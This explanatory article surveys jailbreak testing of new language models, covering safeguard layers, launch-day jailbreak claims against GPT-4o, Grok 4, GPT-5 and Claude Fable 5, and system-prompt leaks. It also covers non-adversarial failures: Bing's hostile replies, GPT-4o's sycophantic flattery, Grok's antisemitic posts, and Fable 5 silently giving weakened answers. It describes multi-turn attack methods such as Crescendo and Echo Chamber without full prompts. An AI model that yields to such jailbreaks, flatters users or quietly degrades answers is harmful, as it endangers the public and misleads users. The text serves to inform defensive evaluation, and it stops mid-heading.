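# Jailbreak testing of newly released language models, and why each release brings surprises

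## What a jailbreak is and what happens when a model is released

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies that offer these models to the public, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, add limits meant to make the model decline requests for help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that those limits are meant to block. The word comes from phones. Early iPhone owners jailbroke their devices to change the background image or install pirated software, according to *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), a study of the first people to attack chatbots.

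When a company releases a new model, hobbyists, academics and security firms start trying to jailbreak it within hours. Many of them call this red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The term comes from war games, where a red team plays the enemy. They attack several separate defences, each of which the developer adds at a different stage of building the model.

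### The layers of safeguards

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text and other content through the model. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. These figures come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Pretraining produces a base model with very broad knowledge. Developers filter some harmful material out of the data, but the chemistry a model needs to tutor a student includes information a poisoner could use.

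Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. The developer shows the base model examples of good answers, then rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises the others. This makes the model likely to refuse requests that resemble the ones covered in training, but it doesn't write a rule into the program or remove the underlying knowledge. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems that attackers can target this training to recover the abilities it restricts.

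The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. It might tell the model to act as a financial assistant and keep its answers short. This setup is vulnerable because the model receives instructions and user text in a single stream. NIST likens this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that check requests or answers and block harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers in Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. When one flags a request or answer, the request goes to a weaker model and the user sees a notice. Monitoring adds another layer, in which staff and software look for patterns of misuse afterward and can ban accounts. OpenAI lists much the same layers for its GPT-6 Astra: trained refusals,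 classifiers, and offline detection of abuse.

This stacking is usually called defence in depth. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers adopt it to limit the damage when any one safeguard fails. How much it helps depends on whether the layers miss the same attacks. If refusal training and a classifier each missed one attack in ten, independently, only one in a hundred would get past both. NIST warns that detection systems may share failures with the models they monitor, in which case more than one in a hundred would get through.

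*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a harmless example of a jailbreak. The researchers asked GPT-4 what tools they would need to cut down a stop sign, and it refused on the ground that the activity was illegal. When they added a short instruction about the form of the answer, GPT-4 listed tools, starting with a sturdy ladder. Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model of the time, also refused the plain question, but it answered a disguised version and recommended a saw. The researchers used an ordinary chat interface and did not change the system prompt, so the layer they defeated was refusal training.

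A customer might put the same question to an imaginary shop's AI assistant, built on such a model and restricted by its system prompt to the shop's own stock. If the customer gets it to discuss road signs, they have bypassed the system prompt but perhaps nothing else, since the model may still refuse to help with vandalism. If it does list the ladder and the saw, refusal training has failed, but a classifier that reads the answer can still withhold it. The customer sees the answer only if the classifier misses it too, and even then monitoring may flag the account later. A claim that somebody "broke" a model therefore means little unless we know which of these layers were switched on.

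### Narrow, universal and minor jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else, such as a trick that works only on forbidden questions about stop signs. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests on a model. It may work on only one model; NIST calls an attack "transferable" if it also works on models other than the one it was first found on. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

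Anthropic adds a milder grade, the minor jailbreak. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, so that only those that look clearly safe get through. This buffer is called the "safety margin". In a minor jailbreak, the user obtains something within the margin, which the classifier should have blocked under its settings but which was unlikely to do harm. For Fable 5, the company made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch. The safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. A wide margin annoys legitimate users and produces more bypasses that are real but trivial. The grading is partly a matter of judgement, and Anthropic is not a neutral judge. By the end of June 2026, it had graded every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor.

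Severity also depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model's answer than with other available tools. Anthropic's proposed scoring system includes uplift as "capability gain", which is low when existing tools, including weaker AI models, would help the user just as much. The stop-sign list offers practically no uplift, because anyone in a hardware shop could supply it. Uplift is easy to confuse with the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a stated scoring rule counts as successful. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer stayed on the topic of the forbidden question, without grading its accuracy or quality. Under such a rule, an attack can have a 100% success rate even if its answers are useless to a criminal.

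### Problems that resemble jailbreaks

Launch-day posts often mix jailbreaks with other things, such as prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacker is a third party, and the victim is often the user. NIST gives the example of a hidden instruction that causes a model in an email program to forward private messages to a stranger. Usage varies, though, and NIST also speaks of "direct" prompt injection when the user types the overriding instructions, which overlaps with jailbreaking.

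A third kind of result is a system prompt leak, in which the user gets the model to reveal its standing instructions. These may contain trade secrets or clues for further attacks. NIST cites researchers who used a small set of fixed queries to extract more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. A leak is not evidence that the same model will help with a weapon. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) makes the general point that one technique can assist another, but achieving one aim does not establish that the next can be achieved.

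Models can also behave oddly when nobody is trying to provoke them. Inie and colleagues interviewed someone who had told a counselling model about some ordinary problems while testing it. The model suggested suicide. The tester had used no trick, so a jailbreak test would never have revealed this behaviour.

### The sequence of a release

Fable 5 was tested in what is now a common order. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) that the company ran safety evaluations and internal red-teaming, followed by adversarial testing from outside. The invited testers included the US government, AISI and other organisations. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that these testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, without finding a universal jailbreak. All of this is pre-release testing, meaning tests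 by staff or invited outsiders before the public has access.

At launch, the developer publishes a system card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Outsiders read it closely, and sometimes the first surprise is in the card itself. Fable 5's card disclosed that the model would give deliberately weakened answers to certain requests about building advanced AI without telling the user. Anthropic said this affected roughly 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that critics objected less to the limit itself than to users not being told about it.

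Once a model is public, people spend launch week probing it for jailbreaks, and the developer patches the weaknesses they find. It can retrain the model, rewrite the system prompt or adjust the classifiers. Anthropic's first major patch to Fable 5 was a new classifier, which also flagged more innocent coding requests. Developers also use old findings in their next round of internal tests. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked it against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

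This sequence ends differently for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded, and releasing a patched version does not fix them. Users who run their own copy can leave out the classifiers and monitoring, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Open-weight models also matter to developers of closed models, because attackers can study the parameters directly and try what they learn on other models. NIST notes that some attacks found this way transfer.

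### What launch day changes

The most obvious change at release is the number of people using the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026, and a popular new model reaches many of them quickly. If ten thousand users each spent 15 minutes trying to jailbreak it, that would come to 2,500 hours, the same order of effort as Fable 5's invited testers put in before launch. A casual user's 15 minutes are worth far less than an expert's, but casual users may try something no expert thought of.

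People's motives also change when a model is released. Invited testers usually work towards a set target, such as getting help with weapons. The early testers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed chose their own tasks, such as getting a chatbot to explain how to raise the dead or to prescribe cannibalism as a cure, which few companies would include in a test plan. Ordinary users, who far outnumber the testers, are not trying to break anything and use the model for whatever comes up in their work or private lives.

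Users can also combine tools and settings in many ways. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary of the Fable 5 launch, lists five levels of reasoning effort, image input, tool use, subagents working in parallel and up to a million tokens (fragments of text) of input. Five effort levels with tools on or off make ten configurations, before anyone varies the language or length of the conversation. Other companies then build the model into their own products with their own system prompts and data, and NIST points out that each of these deployments can open new routes of attack. NIST also cautions that any evaluation captures a model's weaknesses at one moment and may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck will find.

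### Who probes, and what they gain

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public at the end of November 2022, and by the end of the first day users had found several ways round its refusals. The blog post *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected these methods, many of which involved play-acting, such as asking for a scene, a story or a poem, or pretending to be testing the filter. The post also noted signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards. Within the week, Willison (2022), in *A new AI game*, presented the hunt for forbidden answers as a pastime. Earlier attacks on machine learning, such as altering an image so that software mislabels it, took technical skill, but these took only a few sentences of English, and anyone who could read could judge the result. Role-play prompts with named personas spread through Reddit and Twitter, though a prompt that worked one day might fail the next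 after an OpenAI update. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees estimated that the active core was at most a dozen people on Twitter.

Hobbyists are still the most visible group. The 28 people Inie and colleagues interviewed in December 2022 and January 2023 included security testers, students, an artist and somebody who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Most of them attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun, and many also worried about what would happen if nobody did so openly. Some hoped for a job or an audience. The researchers began with the most active people in online discussion and asked each for further names, so the study missed people who keep their jailbreaks to themselves. Pliny the Prompter, a pseudonymous hobbyist who founded a jailbreaking community on Discord, told VentureBeat in 2024 that a new jailbreak felt like a personal victory over a company's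 researchers and resources. Pliny was also doing paid red-teaming by then. Jailbreakers get credit for fast, striking screenshots but very little for careful records, and most of the interviewees had no system for keeping track of their prompts or results.

Academics gain publications from jailbreak testing, but they need results that others can check. Producing those results takes far longer than the week of a model's launch. Wei and colleagues tested their attacks on 32 harmful requests taken from the companies' own red-teaming, then tried the best attacks on 317 more requests that they had not looked at while designing those attacks. They collected the data for each model within six days because the companies kept updating the models. They also told OpenAI and Anthropic about their early results and left the strongest prompts out of the paper.

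Security firms can test a new model nearly as quickly as hobbyists. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, the testing company Promptfoo evaluated it for about half an hour with its own software. D'Angelo described the evaluation on the company's blog in *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment*. An automated test is easier to repeat than a jailbreak shown in a screenshot, but it also advertises the product, and a firm that sells tests has some reason to welcome an alarming score.

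Non-profit groups rely on their independence for credibility. Some run evaluations, and others keep shared records, which hobbyists mostly don't. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance maintains a public database of flaws and incidents, and the security organisation OWASP publishes a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models. In return, these groups gain influence over which flaws everyone else treats as serious.

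Government institutes want to know early what a model could help an attacker do, and to get weak safeguards fixed before launch. AISI tests safeguards and works with developers to improve them. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has tested the safeguards on Fable 5. These institutes can assign expert staff to a model for long periods, and companies show them things the public never sees, but that access depends heavily on the companies' cooperation. In June 2026 Anthropic offered its government partners expanded early access to models and safeguards for any release that materially advances abilities relevant to national security.

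## Reports from the first hours and days after a launch

OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on May 13, 2024. At 2:29 p.m., Pliny the Prompter posted a prompt on X that bypassed the model's refusals. VentureBeat reported that anyone could paste it into ChatGPT to make the model write explicit lyrics or attempt a diagnosis from an uploaded X-ray. OpenAI later patched the jailbreak. Pliny claimed that, to their knowledge, no company had ever fully patched one of their jailbreaks. When people told Pliny that a prompt had stopped working, retrying it a few times or changing a couple of words was enough to get it working again.

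This is better evidence than most launch-day posts offer, because Pliny published the whole prompt. Until the patch, readers could try it themselves instead of trusting a screenshot. The output was fairly tame, though. Pliny counts songs, humour and medical analysis among the good things jailbreaks make available, and a reader could accept that this jailbreak was real while doubting that it put anyone in danger.

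### Grok 4 and GPT-5

By 2025 security firms were publishing launch-week jailbreaks too. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, released Grok 4 on July 9 of that year. Within two days the firm NeuralTrust had jailbroken it by combining two existing methods, according to SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release*. Both methods spread an attack over several messages so that no single message looks harmful enough to trigger a refusal. Microsoft had described one of them, Crescendo, in April 2024. NeuralTrust had developed the other, Echo Chamber, and made it public about two weeks before Grok 4 came out.

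NeuralTrust first tried to get the model to give instructions for making a Molotov cocktail. Echo Chamber alone moved the model towards an answer but didn't produce one. When the researchers added Crescendo, they got the instructions after two more messages. They then tried the combination on other forbidden subjects and reported success rates of 67% for the Molotov cocktail, 50% for making methamphetamine and 30% for toxic substances or chemical weapons.

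Few launch-week reports give success rates, so these figures are welcome, but SecurityWeek doesn't say how many attempts produced them. The 67% could have come from two successes in three attempts. If the 30% came from three successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 65%, and the apparent drop in success rate from petrol bombs to toxins might be chance. SecurityWeek also doesn't say whether a chemist checked the answers. The article includes no response from xAI.

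OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks later, on August 7, 2025. A spokesperson said staff and outsiders had red-teamed it for about 5,000 hours beforehand. Within a day, at least three groups said they had jailbroken it, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. NeuralTrust used Echo Chamber again, this time within a story, and got instructions for making a Molotov cocktail after three messages. The security company Tenable got them after four, using a gradual approach similar to Crescendo that began with an interest in history. The third group, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and found that simple ways of disguising the wording still worked.

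The three messages and the 5,000 hours of testing aren't directly comparable, because the total doesn't show how many hours went on petrol bombs, or whether testers found this weakness and OpenAI judged it tolerable. The system card had also included some warning. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 did about as well as two of its older models, o3 and GPT-4o, on StrongREJECT, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks. The company claimed that a new training method called safe-completion had improved safety against malicious prompts in general, but a careful reader of the card had no particular reason to expect that known jailbreaks would stop working.

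SPLX's scores need more careful reading because they depend heavily on the system prompt. With no safety instructions in that prompt, GPT-5 scored 2.4% for security, 13.6% for safety and 1.7% for "business alignment", where higher is better. Adding basic safety instructions raised those scores to 43.4%, 57.1% and 43%. The model was the same in both runs, so the gains of roughly 40 points came entirely from the system prompt, which the customer controls. The lower scores apply to companies that build on the model without writing safety instructions, not to people using ChatGPT, where OpenAI supplies its own system prompt. SPLX reported significant gaps with that prompt too.

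The headlines came from the first run. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* quotes SPLX calling the raw model "nearly unusable for enterprise out of the box". SPLX sells an AI security platform, which is a reason to consider the test conditions when reading its scores, but it doesn't make them false. Tenable and NeuralTrust reached the same target separately, using different methods. In a statement to SC Media, OpenAI neither confirmed nor disputed the findings, but said that it takes steps against malicious use and keeps improving its safeguards.

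### How a probing session goes

Pliny told VentureBeat that they start on a new model by trying to understand how it thinks. They check whether it will play a role, how it writes poems or songs, whether it can translate or decode text, and what its system prompt might contain. None of this is an attack yet. It tells the tester what the model can do, and therefore which disguises it would be able to follow. (Pliny's account is from memory, and a little loose. They said they had been jailbreaking for about nine months, but by VentureBeat's own dating they had founded their Discord community a year earlier.)

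Testers then try whatever worked last time, since doing so takes almost no effort. NeuralTrust used Echo Chamber on Grok 4 and then on GPT-5 less than a month later. If the old method fails outright, the tester looks at how it failed. A refusal in the model's ordinary conversational voice probably comes from refusal training. A standard notice that the request was sent elsewhere, or a conversation that suddenly disappears, suggests a classifier. Pliny said in 2024 that the hardest systems to jailbreak were those with strict filters that wiped the whole conversation, such as DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot, and those that accepted only limited kinds of input, such as voice. GPT-4o was among the easiest.

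The tester spends most of the session rephrasing the same request as fiction, history or a puzzle, and watching for the point where the conversation stops making progress. NeuralTrust included that check in its procedure for Grok 4. When Echo Chamber stalled, the researchers switched to Crescendo, and within about two more turns the model either complied or detected the intent and refused. Combining methods this way doesn't require inventing a new one, only knowing several existing methods and having the patience to try them.

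Testers usually post a successful jailbreak as a screenshot. They may have abandoned dozens of failed conversations first, and nobody else will hear about those. Few of the jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed kept records, so even testers who wanted to report their failures often couldn't count them.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Shortly afterwards Pliny, by then known as Pliny the Liberator, announced on X that they had "liberated" it. They said they had used sophisticated multi-agent prompting, in which several AI agents generally share the work, and had obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. They posted several screenshots and what they presented as Fable 5's system prompt.

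Anthropic rejected the claim in a statement to SecurityWeek, reported in *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said a true jailbreak would have to get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said Pliny had instead coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, a familiar weakness of nearly all language models, and that doing so doesn't switch off the classifiers, which are the model's strongest protection. Anthropic also examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not written some of them and that the rest contained only general information already available in public. It then reviewed recent use of the model more widely and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

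The dispute is partly about what "jailbreak" means. Anthropic accepted that Fable 5 had written some of the outputs, and it described the model as continuing to answer after refusing. In the ordinary sense of the word, Pliny had probably jailbroken the model's refusal training, but Anthropic reserved the term for something worse. Three weeks later, the company used the word more loosely when it graded the reported jailbreaks as minor. That statement doesn't name Pliny and may have referred mainly to a separate report by Amazon researchers, which had led the US government to put export controls on the model.

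The rest of the dispute is factual, and outsiders can't check most of the claims. Both sides also had a stake in it. Anthropic had just launched a product on the basis of its safeguards, and Pliny had told VentureBeat two years earlier that they wanted people to see guardrails and content filters as "relatively fruitless endeavors". SecurityWeek's article doesn't include a response from Pliny to the rebuttal.

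It is unclear from the screenshots which model wrote the answers. A classifier may have passed some of Pliny's requests to the weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the text in a screenshot could be Opus 4.8's work. A cropped image would leave out the notice of the switch. In a set-up with several agents, another model altogether might have written some of the text. Pliny could have been honestly mistaken about this. A full record of each conversation, naming the model that produced each reply, would have settled the question. Anthropic should have such records on its servers, and could have shown them to a third party such as AISI without publishing anything dangerous.

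Fable 5 also had the silent restriction that Fortune described on requests about building advanced AI. Pliny's four subjects don't fall in that area, but a user who saw no notice still couldn't conclude that no safeguard had intervened.

Anthropic said the answers in Pliny's examples offered no meaningful uplift, while Pliny said the information was useful. They could both be right, since information about chemistry can be useful and still be available in any library. A test for uplift would put the same questions to Opus 4.8 and to a person with a search engine, then have a specialist compare the answers without knowing where each came from. Anthropic ran weaker models on the tasks in the Amazon report and published the results, but for Pliny's examples, SecurityWeek gives only the company's conclusion.

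It is harder to judge from the screenshots whether Pliny beat the classifiers, because the classifiers may not cover all four subjects. SecurityWeek describes the fallback to Opus 4.8 as covering sensitive areas such as cybersecurity and biology, including chemical weapons. It doesn't mention psychological manipulation, so there may have been no classifier for that subject. A convincing test would use a request well inside the blocked area. The tester would first make the request plainly, to confirm that the classifier blocks it, and then repeat it with the jailbreak in several new conversations. If the plain version failed every time and the disguised version regularly got through, the classifier would have a real gap. An independent team would then need to repeat the result using Pliny's method.

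Anthropic's review of recent usage is relevant evidence, but its strength depends on how the company searched. If the reviewers relied on the same classifiers that a jailbreak would have fooled, they would tend to miss the successful jailbreaks. SecurityWeek doesn't describe the search procedure.

Based on what both sides made public, Pliny most likely got past Fable 5's refusal training on some subjects but not the classifiers that guard the most dangerous ones. Pliny showed no output that a specialist had confirmed was dangerous, and Anthropic's explanation fits the way the product works. But the two parties did not publish the evidence needed to confirm this account.

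Two weeks after the launch, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, reported without any of that uncertainty that somebody had bypassed the restriction on creating cyberattacks. The post is a few sentences long and doesn't mention Anthropic's reply. One reader, Matthias Urlichs, asked in the comments what the jailbreak meant, given that Pliny seemed to have needed many tricks and years of practice that the vast majority of users lack.

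Urlichs's point is partly fair. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives a lower score when an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries. It also gives a higher score when the technique is easy to find, and a technique can become easy to find overnight. An expert had to write GPT-4o's jailbreak, but after 2:29 p.m. using it required only copying and pasting. Fable 5's jailbreak could have spread the same way only if Pliny's method fit in a single prompt, and an attack that needs several agents probably would not.

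### System prompts published at launch

Pliny published a supposed system prompt with the Fable 5 claim, a practice that has become a launch-day custom. Early members of Pliny's Discord community used to challenge one another to extract the instructions from customised versions of ChatGPT, and in 2024 Pliny listed such leaks among their main skills. The alleged Fable 5 text covered the model's personality, tone, refusal rules and safety classifiers, and what happens when a request falls back to another model. Five months later, Pliny did the same for the model two versions later. Mowshowitz (2026) linked to that post in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and gave the prompt's length as 950,000 characters.

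At about six characters to a word, that would be nearly 160,000 words, longer than most novels. The figure may well be right, since a system prompt can include descriptions of every tool the model has. But a leaked prompt is hard to verify from the text alone. A language model pressed for its instructions can invent a fluent prompt, or fill the gaps in a real one with plausible rules. Outsiders can best check a leak by extracting the text again in separate conversations, preferably by a different method. The text should come back nearly word for word if it is real, and would tend to change if the model invented it.

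If the leaked instructions are genuine, readers can see what the developer told the model to do, compare it with what the developer told the public, and find rules that nobody announced. A jailbreak screenshot wouldn't show them this. But a leak isn't a jailbreak, and reading about the classifiers doesn't stop them from working.

### The autumn 2026 releases

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach what it calls the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), such a model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections as a result.

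A researcher reported a jailbreak within 24 hours of the release, according to AGI Agent's *LLM Daily* (2026). The jailbreak combined an extended form of Task-in-Prompt, which hides a harmful aim inside an innocent-looking task, with four other attacks that the newsletter doesn't name. Task-in-Prompt had already appeared in a paper at ACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference.

This is the weakest of the launch reports. The newsletter looks automatically compiled and relies on a LinkedIn post and a Reddit discussion. It omits what the researcher obtained, how often the attack worked, and what OpenAI thought of it. The first omission is the most serious for this model. Petrol-bomb instructions would be no more dangerous from GPT-6 Astra than from GPT-5. A working attack on a well-protected computer system would be more serious, but nothing in the report suggests that the researcher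 got one or even tried to.

No substantial jailbreak report seems to have appeared in the launch week of GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November. That is only weak evidence that the model was hard to break, because somebody may have broken it and kept quiet, or posted the result where few people saw it.

### Reading a claim that somebody broke a model in a day

A single jailbreak that other people can repeat proves that a weakness exists, but it gives little evidence of how common the weakness is, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. Suppose that 200 people try to jailbreak a new model on its first day, and each has an independent 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. The headline would most likely be the same if the developer made the next model four times as hard to break. Each person's chance would fall to 0.5%, but the chance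 of at least one success would still be 63% with 200 people trying and over 99% with 1,000.

For the same reason, the time to the first jailbreak is a poor way to rank models. Pliny jailbroke GPT-4o in four hours and called it one of the easiest models. GPT-5 lasted up to a day, so it would rank higher by this measure. Yet when SPLX compared GPT-4o with the new GPT-5 fifteen months after Pliny's jailbreak, it found GPT-4o more robust, especially with added safety instructions. OpenAI may have strengthened GPT-4o in the meantime, or SPLX's scenarios may have tested different things from Pliny's prompt.

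The choice of target also limits what a report can show. SecurityWeek calls the Molotov cocktail a common test to prove a jailbreak. It suits testers because developers train their models to refuse requests for it, any reader can recognise a success, and a firm can describe the result in public with little risk, since the device is simple and widely known. For the same reasons, it is a poor guide to serious misuse. A developer that puts its strongest classifiers around biological weapons and cyberattacks may rely on refusal training alone for petrol bombs. In that case, a tester who gets the recipe has beaten the refusal training but has not tested the classifiers.

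Launch-week reports are more persuasive as evidence that the testers' methods were already known, though testers tend to mention this only in passing. Crescendo was 15 months old when it helped break Grok 4. Echo Chamber had already worked on Grok 4 when NeuralTrust tried it on GPT-5, and the researcher who reported breaking GPT-6 Astra started from a paper published the year before. The developers could have read about all of these techniques before releasing their models.

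## Unexpected behaviour that users notice without attacking the model

In each of those launches, somebody was trying to break the model. People also run into failures when they only want help with an essay, or when they are curious about a new chatbot and keep talking to it. Developers can miss these failures because they mostly test for other problems before release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the safety tests that could then block a ChatGPT update mainly covered direct harm by a malicious user.

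### Long conversations with Bing

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a limited preview of its Bing search engine with a built-in AI chatbot. Within about a week, users were posting replies that sounded wounded or hostile. Newman, in *Microsoft Responds to Feedback About Creepy AI*, quotes one in which Bing accused a user of trying to deceive and annoy it, then added, "I have been a good Bing." GeekWire reported that the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose couldn't sleep after an unsettling conversation with the chatbot.

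Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first seven days of the new Bing, traced the unexpected behaviour to chats of 15 or more questions. It suggested that very long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes picked up the user's tone. Both explanations are plausible, but the post gives no test results to support them.

Someone testing a search engine would normally ask a question and perhaps follow up once or twice, but some Bing preview users chatted for two hours. Microsoft admitted that it hadn't fully envisioned people using Bing for "social entertainment", and argued that it couldn't improve such a product "solely in the lab". In a later update, it announced that it had limited each conversation to six turns and let users choose a precise, balanced or creative tone. The limit kept everyone well short of 15 questions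 without changing the model. It also cut off people who had good reasons for a long chat, and Microsoft said it intended to raise the limit.

### ChatGPT's flattery and its goblins

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

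OpenAI's longer account describes the tests that the update passed. The offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which the company gives a new version to a small group of users and looks at their ratings and usage. Experienced staff also chatted with the model at length, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company gave the good test results more weight than the staff's unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

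The likely cause was a change in training. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The A/B test was badly suited to catching this, because thumbs-up ratings were also one of the things it measured. A model trained partly to win approval will tend to do well on a test that counts approval. (Microsoft's post about Bing had reported 71% thumbs-up for the AI-powered answers, in the same week as the strange conversations.)

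OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to announce even small updates. It also said it would hold back a release over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when the evidence was only qualitative. In some cases it planned to let volunteers try an update first.

A later training problem at OpenAI was much less serious but took months to trace. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming, but when OpenAI launched GPT-5.4 in early 2026, users and staff noticed a bigger increase,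 and it investigated again.

This time OpenAI compared ChatGPT's personality settings. The "Nerdy" personality, which ChatGPT offered at the time, produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Such mentions were therefore nearly 80 times as common per response with the Nerdy setting as without it. OpenAI then looked at answers the model had written during training. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score an answer higher if it mentioned a goblin or gremlin.

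The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but as creature words became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that setting. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because developers reuse a model's own answers as examples in later training, so a rewarded tic can appear in those examples and become stronger.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. When staff tried that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they immediately noticed it mentioning goblins, so the company added an instruction not to mention goblins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were relevant. Willison (2026) posted the instruction on April 28. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick guessed from it that the model would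 otherwise mention goblins a lot, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. OpenAI confirmed this the next day.

An ordinary test would not fail a model for writing "little goblin" once, and OpenAI says none of its evaluations pointed to the problem. The mechanism closely resembles the one behind the flattery, because in both cases a reward meant to improve the model's style also favoured behaviour nobody had asked for.

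### Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on X. On July 8, 2025, the day before xAI released Grok 4, it began posting antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Some users provoked these replies, but others had done nothing to prompt them, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In a statement that day, which Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) quotes, xAI thanked X's users for helping it to identify the problem quickly.

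Later that week, xAI apologised and explained that an update to the code that supplies Grok's instructions, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, had restored old instructions that the company had stopped using. They were live for 16 hours. To find which lines were responsible, xAI removed parts of the instructions and checked whether the behaviour changed (a method called ablation). It blamed three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending politically correct people. Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, which meant producing more hate speech in threads already full of it. The third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

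Microsoft had listed the same tendency as an accidental fault in Bing two years earlier. xAI's old instructions told Grok to do it deliberately.

xAI removed the old code, reworked the system and said it would publish the new system prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The statement doesn't mention any test of the update before it went live. Nobody had retrained the model for this change, so tests of the model alone, done earlier with other instructions, could not have predicted the result. A short test with the new instructions and a few hostile threads might well have done so.

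This explanation may be incomplete. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend to say that it should not shy away from politically incorrect claims. That sentence is not one of the three that xAI blamed, though it encourages much the same behaviour. Elon Musk gave a different explanation, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", which fits the provoked replies better than the unprovoked ones. Outsiders could read the published prompts but could not repeat xAI's ablations.

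The Decoder was also sceptical, and pointed out that xAI had disclosed little about Grok's training data. It reported that Grok 4's visible reasoning showed the model searching for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. xAI said it would correct this in the model itself, which suggests that the cause was not just a bad line in the system prompt.

### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

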